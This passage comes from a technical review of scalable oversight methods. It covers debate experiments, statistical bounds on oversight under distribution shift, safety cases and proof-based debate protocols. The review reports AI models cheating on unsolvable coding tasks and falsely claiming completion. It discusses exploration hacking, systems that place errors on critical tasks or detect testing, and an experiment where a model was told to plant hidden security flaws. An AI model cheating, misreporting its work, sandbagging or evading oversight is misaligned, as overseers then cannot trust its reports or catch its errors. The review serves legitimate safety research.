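For a judge working alone or watching a simultaneous debate, this score equals 4p − 2, where p is the judge's average probability for the right answer. Debate therefore raised p from about 81 per cent to about 85 per cent. Debate's lead over consultancy was much larger, mainly because consultancy did badly. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate.

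In debate, agents that were better at persuading the judge also had a larger agent score difference. This is encouraging for more capable systems, but the result comes from five agents and one dataset. A team can measure the agent score difference on a new family of tasks only if it has trusted answers, because it must know which answer is true to set up the two runs. The team must also assume that a model told to argue for a falsehood does so as well as a genuinely deceptive one would.

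### A critic for code and logic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* returns to tasks in which the judge can see everything. A proposer answers a problem, and a critic, another copy of the same model, agrees or disagrees and gives reasons. A weaker judge then decides whether the answer is correct, and its verdict could serve as a reward in training. The baseline is open consultancy, which has no critic.

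The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, whose answers a computer can check. The score is macro-F1, on a scale of 0 to 100. It gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 74 per cent of the answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer is 74 per cent accurate but has a macro-F1 of only about 43.

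The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking, according to a review of correct verdicts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy (95% interval) | Checking, consultancy | Checking, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% | 91% |
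| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, it lowered the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many correct answers as they did without it. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's own account of the study, describes a problem about building a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's program ruled out only values of s below n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. With a critic, the judge learned the true minimum and was given a small test, n = 3 and s = 3, for which no tree exists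 because the sum must be at least 5. The judge checked this and rejected the program.

In one of the failures, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output for n = 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, did not compare this objection with the code and wrongly replied that the code handled the case separately.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the answer and this message reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate on 94 to 99 per cent of problems. Kenton and colleagues also found that cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect. However, these models had not trained as debaters, and training might teach them to use later rounds better.

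The size of the gain also depended heavily on the judge. The researchers repeated the verdicts on the Qwen3.5-122B debates with a stronger judge and with a simpler prompt that did not tell the judge to be sceptical:

| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 69 | 83 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 77 | 85 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 81 | 84 | 3 |
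| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 82 | 84 | 2 |

Debate's score hardly changed, while consultancy's rose by up to 13 points. About half of the original 14-point gain came from a prompt that weakened the baseline. On a new family of tasks, the gain could also shrink simply because the judge is already good at them.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes two conditions for success. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objections instead of summarising them. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings, and neither held in the two that failed.

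This pattern is weak evidence because it rests on only five pairings. A measure unrelated to debate would rank the three successes above the two failures by chance one time in ten, and the researchers considered several measures, which makes a chance match more likely. Both puzzle pairings used very capable models, so the results do not show whether debate would help weaker models with puzzles.

The condition on the critic also nearly restates the result. In the successful pairings, the judge's score after hearing the critic was within three points of the critic's own score, so the judge's gain had to be about as large as the critic's lead over the unaided judge. A team that trusted the critic could have used its verdict without a judge. A separate judge is valuable mainly when the critic might be dishonest, and the experiment did not include dishonest critics.

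Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both conditions on a small labelled sample before using debate on a new kind of task. If the critic and the judge disagree about 25 per cent of answers and the critic is ten percentage points more accurate, a team needs about 190 trusted answers to detect the difference with 80 per cent power, using the formula for paired comparisons. The team could also use those answers to score debate directly. It needs no trusted answers to see whether the judge checks objections, because a reviewer can compare the judge's reasoning with the code or the puzzle.

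Mathematics was harder to supervise through debate. In pilot debates on problems marked only by their final answers, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the right answer through nonsensical steps. This also happened on olympiad problems from the previous few months, which the models were unlikely to have memorised. A critic could therefore find a real error in the reasoning and still be wrong to reject the answer. The researchers now plan to use problems with marks for individual steps.

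### Resolving disagreements instead of debating them

Jiang and colleagues compared debate with disagreement resolution, their collaborative protocol, on three sets of expert-level multiple-choice questions: GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. They kept 620 questions on which exactly one of two AI consultants was right at first. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, and each exchange lasted at most five turns.

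In another baseline, each consultant argued its case separately and the judge read both. The table gives average accuracy across the datasets and judges.

| Consultants | Stronger consultant alone | Separate arguments | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.4% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 64.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
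| Overall | 64.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of dataset, consultants and judge, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference excluded zero in eight of them. However, a judge who guessed at random between the two answers would score 50 per cent on these questions, so debate was not difficult to beat. Debate also did worse on average than having the judge read the two separate arguments.

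Always taking the stronger consultant's answer would have been slightly more accurate than disagreement resolution. A team would have to know which consultant was stronger, but because that consultant is right in 65 per cent of disagreements, a team with 25 labelled disagreements could identify it more than nine times in ten.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, contributed very little, accepting the consultants' answer in 605 of the 607 cases where they agreed. This is almost the blind trust that the agent score difference penalises, and the judge would probably also have accepted a falsehood if the consultants had agreed on it. Jiang and colleagues assume that consultants are generally honest, an assumption that also limits the theory of cooperative debaters.

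Results on a new family of tasks are hard to predict, even from the same models' results on other datasets. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as consultants, disagreement resolution reached 65 to 68 per cent on GPQA and SuperGPQA. It fell to about 38 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, although Claude alone was right on 64 per cent of those questions. The consultant with the right answer must have given it up in about six cases out of ten. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, disagreement resolution still reached about 60 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam.

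Jiang and colleagues think success depends on calibration, meaning how well a consultant's stated confidence matches its chance of being right. To measure this, they convert high, medium and low confidence to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, then average the squared difference between that number and 1 for right answers or 0 for wrong ones. Lower scores are better, and the consultants scored about 0.1 when right and 0.5 when wrong.

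These scores do not show that confidence was informative. GLM-4.6 scored about 0.07 when right and 0.54 when wrong, and a consultant that always reported high confidence would score almost the same, 0.06 and 0.56. A better test would compare how often a consultant is right at each confidence level, which on a new family again requires trusted answers.

### Training a prover and an estimator

The experiments above used models that had not learned to debate by playing the debate game. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train both sides of prover–estimator debate, a protocol with its own theoretical guarantees. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims. The estimator gives each one a probability of being true, and the prover chooses one to break down further. An oracle checks the final claim. The prover earns a reward for exposing bad estimates, and the estimator learns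 to bring its probabilities closer to the oracle's verdicts.

The experiments used questions about QuALITY stories, with a Llama model of 1 billion parameters in each role and larger commercial models as the oracle. Training did not work, and the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60 per cent. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters showed no clear improvement either. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator gave all of them probabilities near one half even though it could read the story.

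Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives do not translate into something models can learn by ordinary training. They also write that the agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with a prover that barely changed and rarely earned a positive reward. The prover received an update only every fifth iteration, or 20 updates in a run of 100 iterations. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 iterations. The experiment shows that small models failed to learn the game under these conditions, but not what would happen once debaters had learned to play well. Guan and Hou also report no accuracy on held-out questions.

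Other researchers have had more success with a simpler form of debate. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a study by Arnesen and colleagues, who trained a calibrated judge and fine-tuned a Llama model to debate. The judge became more accurate as the debater became stronger.

Guan and Hou blame incoherent smaller claims, an unreliable oracle and poorly calibrated estimates, which suggests checking for all three before training on a new family. A person can read the smaller claims to see whether they bear on the original one. Asking the oracle the same question several times will reveal some of its unreliability, although an oracle can be consistently wrong. Only the calibration check strictly requires trusted answers, in this case for the smaller claims.

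### Families as the unit of evidence

These studies contain thousands of questions but few task families. The agent score difference and prover–estimator experiments each used one dataset, the code and logic study used two, and Jiang and colleagues used three. Kenton and colleagues used eight datasets for their nine tasks, because GPQA appears twice.

Questions from the same family tend to give similar results. They share a format, a subject and often a typical mistake, so the 128th logic puzzle reveals little about debate on medical questions that the first 127 did not. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two questions in the same family. If there are F families with m questions each, the average is as precise as one from

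Fm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent questions. Kenton and colleagues had 9 × 128 = 1,152 questions. If ρ = 0.1, these are worth 1,152/13.7, or about 84 independent questions. With 200 questions per task the figure would be about 86, and with unlimited questions it would be 90.

In the earlier example, comparing two protocols that differ by five points required about 620 shared tasks. If ρ = 0.1, a family of 128 questions provides only as much information as about nine independent questions, so the team would need 67 families to establish that the difference holds on average across all families.

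ρ matters a great deal, but nobody seems to have measured it for debate. In the five-point example, ρ = 0.1 means that debate's benefit varies between families with a standard deviation of about 14 points. If the standard deviation were five points, ρ would be about 0.013 and the 1,152 questions would be equivalent to about 440 independent ones. The fall from about 66 to 38 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam suggests that large differences between families occur. They also occur with trained judges, since training did not improve the performance of the judge that Gill and colleagues tested on an unfamiliar benchmark.

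A team may also want to know the share s of all task families in which debate beats the alternative by any margin. If nine families are drawn at random, the chance that debate wins in all nine is s⁹, which falls to 5 per cent when s is about 0.72. After nine successes out of nine, the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound on s is therefore about 72 per cent, so the alternative could still be better in more than a quarter of families.

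| Families tested, all favouring debate | Lower bound on the share that do |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 8 | 69% |
| 9 | 72% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

For Kenton and colleagues' comparison of debate with consultancy, the bound is 72 per cent if all nine tasks count as separate families and 69 per cent if the two versions of GPQA count as one. One exception among nine families would lower the bound from 72 to 57 per cent.

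Even these bounds are optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the team draws families at random from all those on which it might use debate. Researchers choose benchmarks that have clear questions and reliable answer keys, which excludes tasks such as a research proposal or a long engineering project, where nobody can easily supply an answer key. The calculation also treats the winner on each family as known, although a sample of about 100 questions will sometimes identify the wrong winner.

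A team could get more information from the same number of trusted answers by spreading them over more families. If ρ = 0.1, 1,152 questions from 96 families, with 12 from each, would be equivalent to about 550 independent questions instead of 84. SuperGPQA covers 285 graduate disciplines, which is enough for such a test. But all its questions are multiple-choice, so a benefit that held across its disciplines might still disappear on tasks with open-ended answers.

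## From training tasks to deployment

Even if a team uses its protocol only on the task families it tested, the mix of tasks will change in deployment. If D is the distribution of training tasks and D′ is the distribution in deployment, two inequalities limit how far the error of a fixed protocol can rise from D to D′.

The total variation distance, TV(D, D′), is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any one set of tasks. The tasks on which the protocol errs form such a set, so

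new error ≤ old error + TV(D, D′).

Alternatively, suppose no task is more than B times as likely under D′ as under D. Each task's contribution to the error can then grow at most B-fold, so

new error ≤ B × old error.

With a training error of 2 per cent and B = 10, this ratio bound limits the deployment error to 20 per cent, and the protocol can reach that limit. Suppose 5 per cent of training tasks are unfamiliar and the rest are routine, and the protocol errs only on unfamiliar tasks, getting 40 per cent of them wrong. Its training error is then 2 per cent. If half of the deployment tasks are unfamiliar, its deployment error is 20 per cent. The total variation distance between the training and deployment distributions is 0.45, so the distance bound is looser, at 47 per cent.

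The distance bound is more useful when a few deployment tasks are entirely new. If 3 per cent of deployment tasks are of a kind that never appeared in training and the rest follow D, the distance bound limits the new error to 5 per cent, whereas no finite B exists.

A team that can recognise the different kinds of task should score them separately. In the example, 1,000 training tasks would include about 50 unfamiliar ones, enough to notice an error rate near 40 per cent. The team could then weight the two error rates by how often it expects each kind of task in deployment.

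### Tasks that nobody can score

A training sample contains only tasks with trusted answers. The training distribution D therefore gives probability zero to any task that nobody can score, and the ratio bound fails if such tasks appear in deployment. The total variation distance is then at least u, the share of deployment tasks that nobody can score. If u is 60 per cent and the error on D is 2 per cent, the distance bound is at least 62 per cent. More training tasks would not bring the distance below u, because they would also need trusted answers. Scalable oversight is meant for settings where u is large, and in those settings neither bound rules out a protocol that is wrong almost every time.

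AI systems can behave very differently on tasks they cannot do than on tasks they can. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' tests on coding tasks that had no solution. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of attempts. Developers could not have measured either rate using only solvable tasks.

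Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with plans to have AI agents carry out alignment research, much of which has no clear criteria for success and is hard for people to judge. One option is to train the agents on an easier proxy task. For example, the true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. They set out three conditions for this to work:

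- Success on the proxy reliably indicates success on the true task.
- That link survives the change from training to deployment.
- Performance itself survives the same change.

A team that selects an oversight protocol on scorable tasks relies on the same conditions. It can keep scoring proxy tasks after deployment to check whether performance on them holds up. But it cannot observe the link between the proxy tasks and the true task, before or after deployment, without scoring the true task. Bowkis and colleagues consider the change from training to deployment less worrying, since developers can continue training on deployment data.

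They see two ways to validate a proxy. Researchers could learn enough about how models generalise to predict the result, or they could find better ways to score the true task, perhaps through scalable oversight. Using scalable oversight would be circular for a team validating an oversight protocol, unless the team already trusted another protocol.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments on two kinds of task with known answers: tasks that only experts can score, as in sandwiching, and research problems whose solutions appeared after the model's training data ended. UK AISI's alignment team warns that alignment methods may work unusually well on tasks that people can easily oversee, in which case tests on those tasks would systematically hide failures.

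### When the debaters change

The bounds above concern the tasks, but the guarantee for a list of protocols also assumed fixed debaters. If a developer trains the debaters to win under the chosen protocol, or replaces them with a stronger model, the measured score applies only to the old debaters, and no general inequality relates it to the score with the new ones.

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. The judge accepts all the right answers, catches 80 of the wrong ones and accepts the other 20. The developer then trains the system to get its answers accepted. If this turns 40 of the 80 caught errors into right answers and the other 40 into errors that the judge misses, the system is right 94 per cent of the time instead of 90, but the judge accepts all 60 of the remaining errors. The judge's error rate has risen from 2 to 6 per cent, although the judge itself has not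 changed.

Bowkis and colleagues expect this kind of optimisation pressure to concentrate errors where reviewers are least likely to notice them. They also expect AI agents to make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For instance, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

Training can also improve judge accuracy, as it did for Arnesen and colleagues, so the team has to measure accuracy again after training. For a single protocol and a five-point margin, Hoeffding's inequality again requires 738 fresh tasks. Training may also change the ranking of protocols, and comparing fifty protocols with trained debaters would require fifty training runs.

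Preparing for a stronger model that does not exist yet is harder. Overman and Bayati mention a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues on how the probability of successful oversight varies with the capability gap between the overseer and the system it oversees. The team could extrapolate from a trend across existing models, but learning-theory guarantees would not cover the extrapolation.

UK AISI suggests measuring how well an oversight method works on a system that starts out misaligned. A red team trains a model to have harmful goals, using any data and training methods it chooses within a limit on computing power. Other researchers then apply the oversight method without knowing what the red team did, and measure how much of the harmful behaviour remains. This is a harder test than ordinary tasks, but it is limited by the red team's skill and the abilities of current models.

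### Rare errors

Suppose the debaters and the task distribution stay the same, and the protocol makes no errors on n independent tasks. If its true error rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. For 3,000 tasks the limit is 0.1 per cent, which still allows about ten errors in 10,000 uses. Showing with the same confidence that the chance of any error in 10,000 uses is at most 5 per cent would take about 584,000 tasks without an error.

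At these rates, mistakes in the answer key outnumber the errors the team is looking for. If 1 per cent of the answers in the key are wrong, even a perfect protocol will appear to fail on about 30 of 3,000 tasks, and experts will have to re-examine each one.

Standard learning theory treats failures as spread at random over the distribution, but UK AISI points out that the worst case for safety is a capable system that controls where they occur. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 tasks are critical and the protocol's error rate is 0.1 per cent. If errors fall at random, there is about a 1 per cent chance that any of the ten critical tasks goes wrong. If the system can choose where errors fall, all ten can go wrong at the same overall error rate.

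A test on 3,000 tasks from the same pool would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one critical task, so it would probably reveal a system that always failed on them. But it would not reveal the failure if the critical tasks had no trusted answers, or if the system could tell that it was being tested. In the second case, the system could get a perfect score and still have any error rate in deployment.

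### The safety case for debate

UK AISI wants developers to support the use of debate with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its sketch requires the developer to defend four claims:

- Training has taught the systems to play the debate game well.
- The game rewards correct answers if the systems play well.
- Their behaviour stays similar in deployment.
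- Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

Good scores on training tasks are some evidence for the claims about training and rewards, but the claims about deployment and rare errors need separate arguments. Even the claim about training is hard to establish, because a system might engage in exploration hacking, which means avoiding trying the behaviour that training would reinforce. UK AISI proposes checking for this by freezing one debater and continuing to train the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward does not fall much, this is some evidence that exploration hacking did not hold back the original training.

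UK AISI's main suggestion for handling changes in deployment is online training, in which the system keeps learning from the tasks it receives, so that the training tasks follow any change in the distribution. However, AISI acknowledges in its learning-theory agenda that this gives only an average-case bound on regret (here, the number of errors beyond those of the best fixed strategy). A typical bound grows as √T over T tasks. If constants are set to one and the best strategy never errs, the bound allows 100 errors in 10,000 tasks and 1,000 in a million. The allowed error rate falls from 1 to 0.1 per cent, but any of those errors could be the critical one. Online training also needs an accurate reward on every new task, and the judge supplying it may be unreliable on those tasks.

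One simple safeguard is to average over many outputs so that nobody acts on a single response. If each response is wrong 5 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of 11 responses is wrong about six times in a million. But if one system writes all 11 and deliberately errs on the same tasks each time, the majority is still wrong 5 per cent of the time.

AISI also lists as open problems whether something like online training could work on proposed actions before the system carries them out, and whether systems could abstain when they are unsure. Abstaining prevents some errors, but it also removes the difficult cases the overseer would have learned most from.

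### Calibration before and during use

Conformal calibration sets a protocol's level of caution using tasks with known outcomes. In its usual form, the team gives each of 99 scored tasks a number that measures how far the protocol was from the trusted answer, such as one minus the judge's probability for that answer. The team uses the 95th smallest number as a threshold and, on a new task, keeps every answer whose number is at or below it. The right answer is kept with probability at least 95 per cent, because its number is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, and only the top five ranks exceed the threshold.

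This argument requires the 100 tasks to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. If the new task comes from a harder distribution, its number will tend to rank near the top and the guarantee fails.

Overman and Bayati's system, in which weaker overseers check an AI agent, avoids the assumption by adjusting its caution after every action. The penalty Δ(a) for an action a is the sum, over all overseers, of the absolute difference between their scores for a and for a safe fallback. If U(a) is the agent's own score for the action, the system picks the action with the highest

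U(a) − λΔ(a).

It then observes the loss ℓ, which is 1 for a bad outcome and 0 for a good one, and changes λ by η(ℓ − α), where α is the target rate of bad outcomes and η is the step size.

Suppose that above some level λ̄ the system always picks the fallback, which never has a bad outcome. Then λ can never rise above λ̄ + η, because a bad outcome can happen only while λ is below λ̄. Since λ rises with every bad outcome and falls with every good one, this ceiling limits the number of bad outcomes. If λ starts at λ₀, their rate over T actions is at most

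α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / T.

With α = 5 per cent, λ₀ = 0, λ̄ = 1 and η = 0.1, the bound is 16 per cent after 100 actions and 5.1 per cent after 10,000.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software issues from SWE-bench Lite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each issue, with different amounts of effort. In half the cases, on average, the researchers told the model to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. The least thorough patch, which never had this instruction, was the fallback. Ten overseers, each a call to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, received the patch and four random files from the project. The last column is an added calculation of how many issues a random choice between the fallback and the most thorough patch would solve at the same rate of planted flaws.

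| Method | Planted flaws | Issues solved | Issues solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of flaws stayed close to the target or below it. But the theorem applies to any overseers that give the fallback a different score from the other actions, however poor their judgement, so meeting the target is not evidence that they recognised the flaws. The overseers' contribution shows in the number of issues solved, which was 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points higher than with random choice, or one to four more issues out of 300. This gain could partly come from the third patch, which the system could choose and which never had a planted flaw.

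The adjustment was more clearly useful when conditions changed. In another test, the share of thorough patches with planted flaws jumped from 20 to 80 per cent partway through. The system stayed within about two points of its target, while a majority vote with an adjustable threshold went well above it.

In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played text adventures that reward unethical choices. The violation rate over 100 steps was 21.5 per cent without oversight and 6.2 per cent with oversight that had a target of 5 per cent. Sonnet 4.5 also counted the violations, so neither figure would include any that it could not recognise.

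Feedback is the most demanding part of the method. In the software experiment, the researchers knew which patches contained a planted flaw, but in deployment, oversight has to find the flaws. If reviewers eventually find only half of them, the system keeps the rate of detected flaws at 5 per cent, while the true rate can settle at 10 per cent. If an action's outcome takes up to 1,000 further actions to emerge, the bound over the first 10,000 actions rises by ten percentage points. Overman and Bayati say that controlling a long-run rate is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

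### Protocols proved correct in advance

A mathematical proof can replace part of the sampling. If a team can prove that a protocol's rules guarantee that honest debaters win, it does not have to fit those rules to training tasks or estimate how often they reward the wrong side. The team still needs debaters who can play well, and the proof has its own assumptions.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which a human checks a fixed number of steps, however long the argument is. For a legal contract, this could mean reading a few sentences instead of the whole document. The honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. However, the debaters must be able to write out the complete argument in enough detail for a person to check any step.

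In recursive debate, the debaters expand only the disputed part of an argument, but this allows a dishonest debater to hide a mistake. Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes and the dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The dishonest debater divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that the number is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. The honest debater therefore knows that one of the claims is false but cannot say which, a difficulty called the obfuscated arguments problem.

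Prover–estimator debate, which Guan and Hou tried to train, responds to this problem by letting the honest side express its uncertainty (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*). Suppose one of q subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a probability of 1/q of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover challenges is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 1/q and the reward for exposing the error is small.

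The protocol works for problems with a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each answer to a subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. For example, if a conclusion needs all of 99 subclaims to be true, one error in a randomly chosen subclaim always changes it, although each subclaim is wrong with probability only 1/99, so ρ is 99. If the conclusion depends on a majority vote and two thirds of the subclaims support it, a quarter of the supporting ones must be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4.

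Li and colleagues' sensitive-debate protocol, the successor to prover–estimator debate, uses the same quantity but replaces the estimator's probabilities with a fixed rule. The prover splits its claim into subclaims and says whether each is true. Its opponent, the challenger, then gives each subclaim a non-negative weight. If reversing the answers to a set of subclaims would change the conclusion, the weights in that set must add up to at least 1. The smallest total weight over all subclaims that meets this condition is the fractional block sensitivity, which equals the smallest ρ for which the argument is stable. If it exceeds an agreed limit, the prover loses at once. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, and the prover defends it in the same way. After d levels, a human checks the last subclaim.

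If the prover's claim is false, correcting its wrong answers would change the conclusion. Those wrong answers therefore have a total weight of at least 1 out of ρ, and the challenger picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ, without needing to know which they are. Over d levels, the chance of catching the prover is at least 1/ρᵈ. An honest prover with a sufficiently stable argument never loses, so the team can repeat the debate and reject the claim after a single loss. For three levels with the same ρ at each:

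| How the subclaims support the conclusion | ρ | Lowest chance of catching a false claim | Debates needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 90% in support | 2.25 | 1 in 11 | 33 |
| Majority vote, two thirds in support | 4 | 1 in 64 | 191 |
| Majority vote, 55% in support | 11 | 1 in 1,331 | about 3,990 |
| All of 99 must be true | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | about 2.9 million |

Each debate takes one human judgement. With 99 subclaims at every level, there are 970,299 final questions, so 191 judgements is far less work than checking them all, but the last row takes more. Li and colleagues' lower bound shows that some of this work is unavoidable. With ρ = 4 and three levels, any protocol that can only ask for human judgements needs at least 58 to give the right answer 95 per cent of the time.

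Prover–estimator debate protects against false claims on average over a distribution of tasks, so the bounds for changing distributions apply to it too. Its successor has a worst-case guarantee that does not depend on the distribution. If deployment brings tasks without stable arguments, the successor's prover will lose debates about true claims, but false claims will not become harder to catch. The successor's guarantee also holds for any prover strategy, while the estimator in prover–estimator debate has to adapt to a particular prover.

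This protection depends on the human's final judgement, which the theorem treats as correct by definition. If the human makes random mistakes on 1 per cent of final questions, an honest prover has about an 85 per cent chance of losing at least one of 191 debates. The team could allow a few losses and hold more debates, but this stops working once the human's error rate is about 1 in 64, the rate at which a dishonest prover may lose debates.

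### Interactive proofs with one prover

Debate needs two AI systems of similar ability, at least one of them honest. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes the second system and instead assumes that the computation is robust. A computation that consults a human many times is ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the human's answers never changes the result. Later questions can depend on earlier answers, so those questions are recomputed after each change.

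In one protocol, the prover works out all the questions and answers and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the list. It then gives a short proof that the listed answers lead to the claimed result. The verifier opens random entries and asks the human to check them. If at most a fraction ε of the entries are wrong, robustness ensures the result is still right. If more are wrong, each check has more than an ε chance of finding an error. For ε = 5 per cent, 59 checks then find an error with probability at least 95 per cent, however long the list is.

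The cryptography protects only against provers with feasible computing power. Chen and colleagues give another protocol that works against provers with unlimited computing power, but it requires more checks when questions depend on earlier answers. Some assumption about the computation's structure is necessary, because Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had shown that no such proof system can exist for every computation that queries a black box. If the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check them all.

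Chen and colleagues think robustness is natural for human judgement, because a result that a few human errors could overturn would not mean much. They suggest making a computation more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps with occasional slips but not with a mistake that everyone makes.

### Testing the assumptions on a sample

A sample can disprove stability or robustness much more easily than it can confirm them. Suppose a computation uses 1,000 human answers and its result changes only if ten particular answers are all wrong. The computation is not 5 per cent robust, because errors in just 1 per cent of the answers can change its result. A researcher who tests it by changing a random 5 per cent of the answers has about one chance in ten trillion of changing all ten, but a dishonest prover could choose those ten. The researcher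 therefore has to search for damaging combinations or analyse how the computation combines its answers.

The theorem for prover–estimator debate also requires stability on almost every task. It guarantees correct answers on more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of tasks if stable arguments exist and the prover can answer all their subclaims, with each condition failing on at most a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of tasks. For 95 per cent accuracy with ρ = 4 and three levels (d = 3), each condition may fail on at most one task in 25,600. To confirm either condition at 95 per cent confidence, the team would need about 76,700 tasks without a failure. It would also need the right answers to the subclaims, because stability is defined around the true answers.

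Neither debate protocol needs stability to catch false claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a condition for usefulness, not for safety. In the successor protocol, the challenger also checks sensitivity in every debate, using the prover's stated answers. The team therefore doesn't have to infer from training tasks that a given argument is stable. It can count how often the prover finds an argument that passes this check, even on tasks that nobody can score. UK AISI hopes for tests of this kind, which check a method's assumptions without requiring answers to superhuman tasks.

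The proofs also assume that everyone agrees on how the subclaims combine. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing protocols can handle an overall safety assessment, which combines many uncertain, related findings. Suppose ten papers suggest that a model is safe, and all rely on one assumption that has a 10 per cent chance of being false. If the papers are treated as independent, it seems almost impossible that they are all wrong, but the real chance is 10 per cent. Stability limits the damage from such correlations, because its definition covers errors that occur together. If the conclusion follows a majority vote and all the papers support it, ρ is at most 2, so the chance of a wrong conclusion is at most 20 per cent. Somebody still has to decide that a majority vote is the right way to combine the papers.

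A mistake in a definition can also undermine a proof. An earlier version of the prover–estimator paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. That definition used conditional probabilities, and the corrected one limits the probability that each answer is wrong. Three researchers who joined as authors found and fixed the error.

Human judgement on the final questions is easier to test, since those questions are simple enough for experts to score. But testing on random questions can be misleading here too, because a dishonest prover could steer the debate towards the few that people get wrong. UK AISI is looking for protocols that assume people are wrong on some unknown small fraction of questions. Such a protocol would check whether errors on any fraction of that size could reverse the answer, and report uncertainty if they could.
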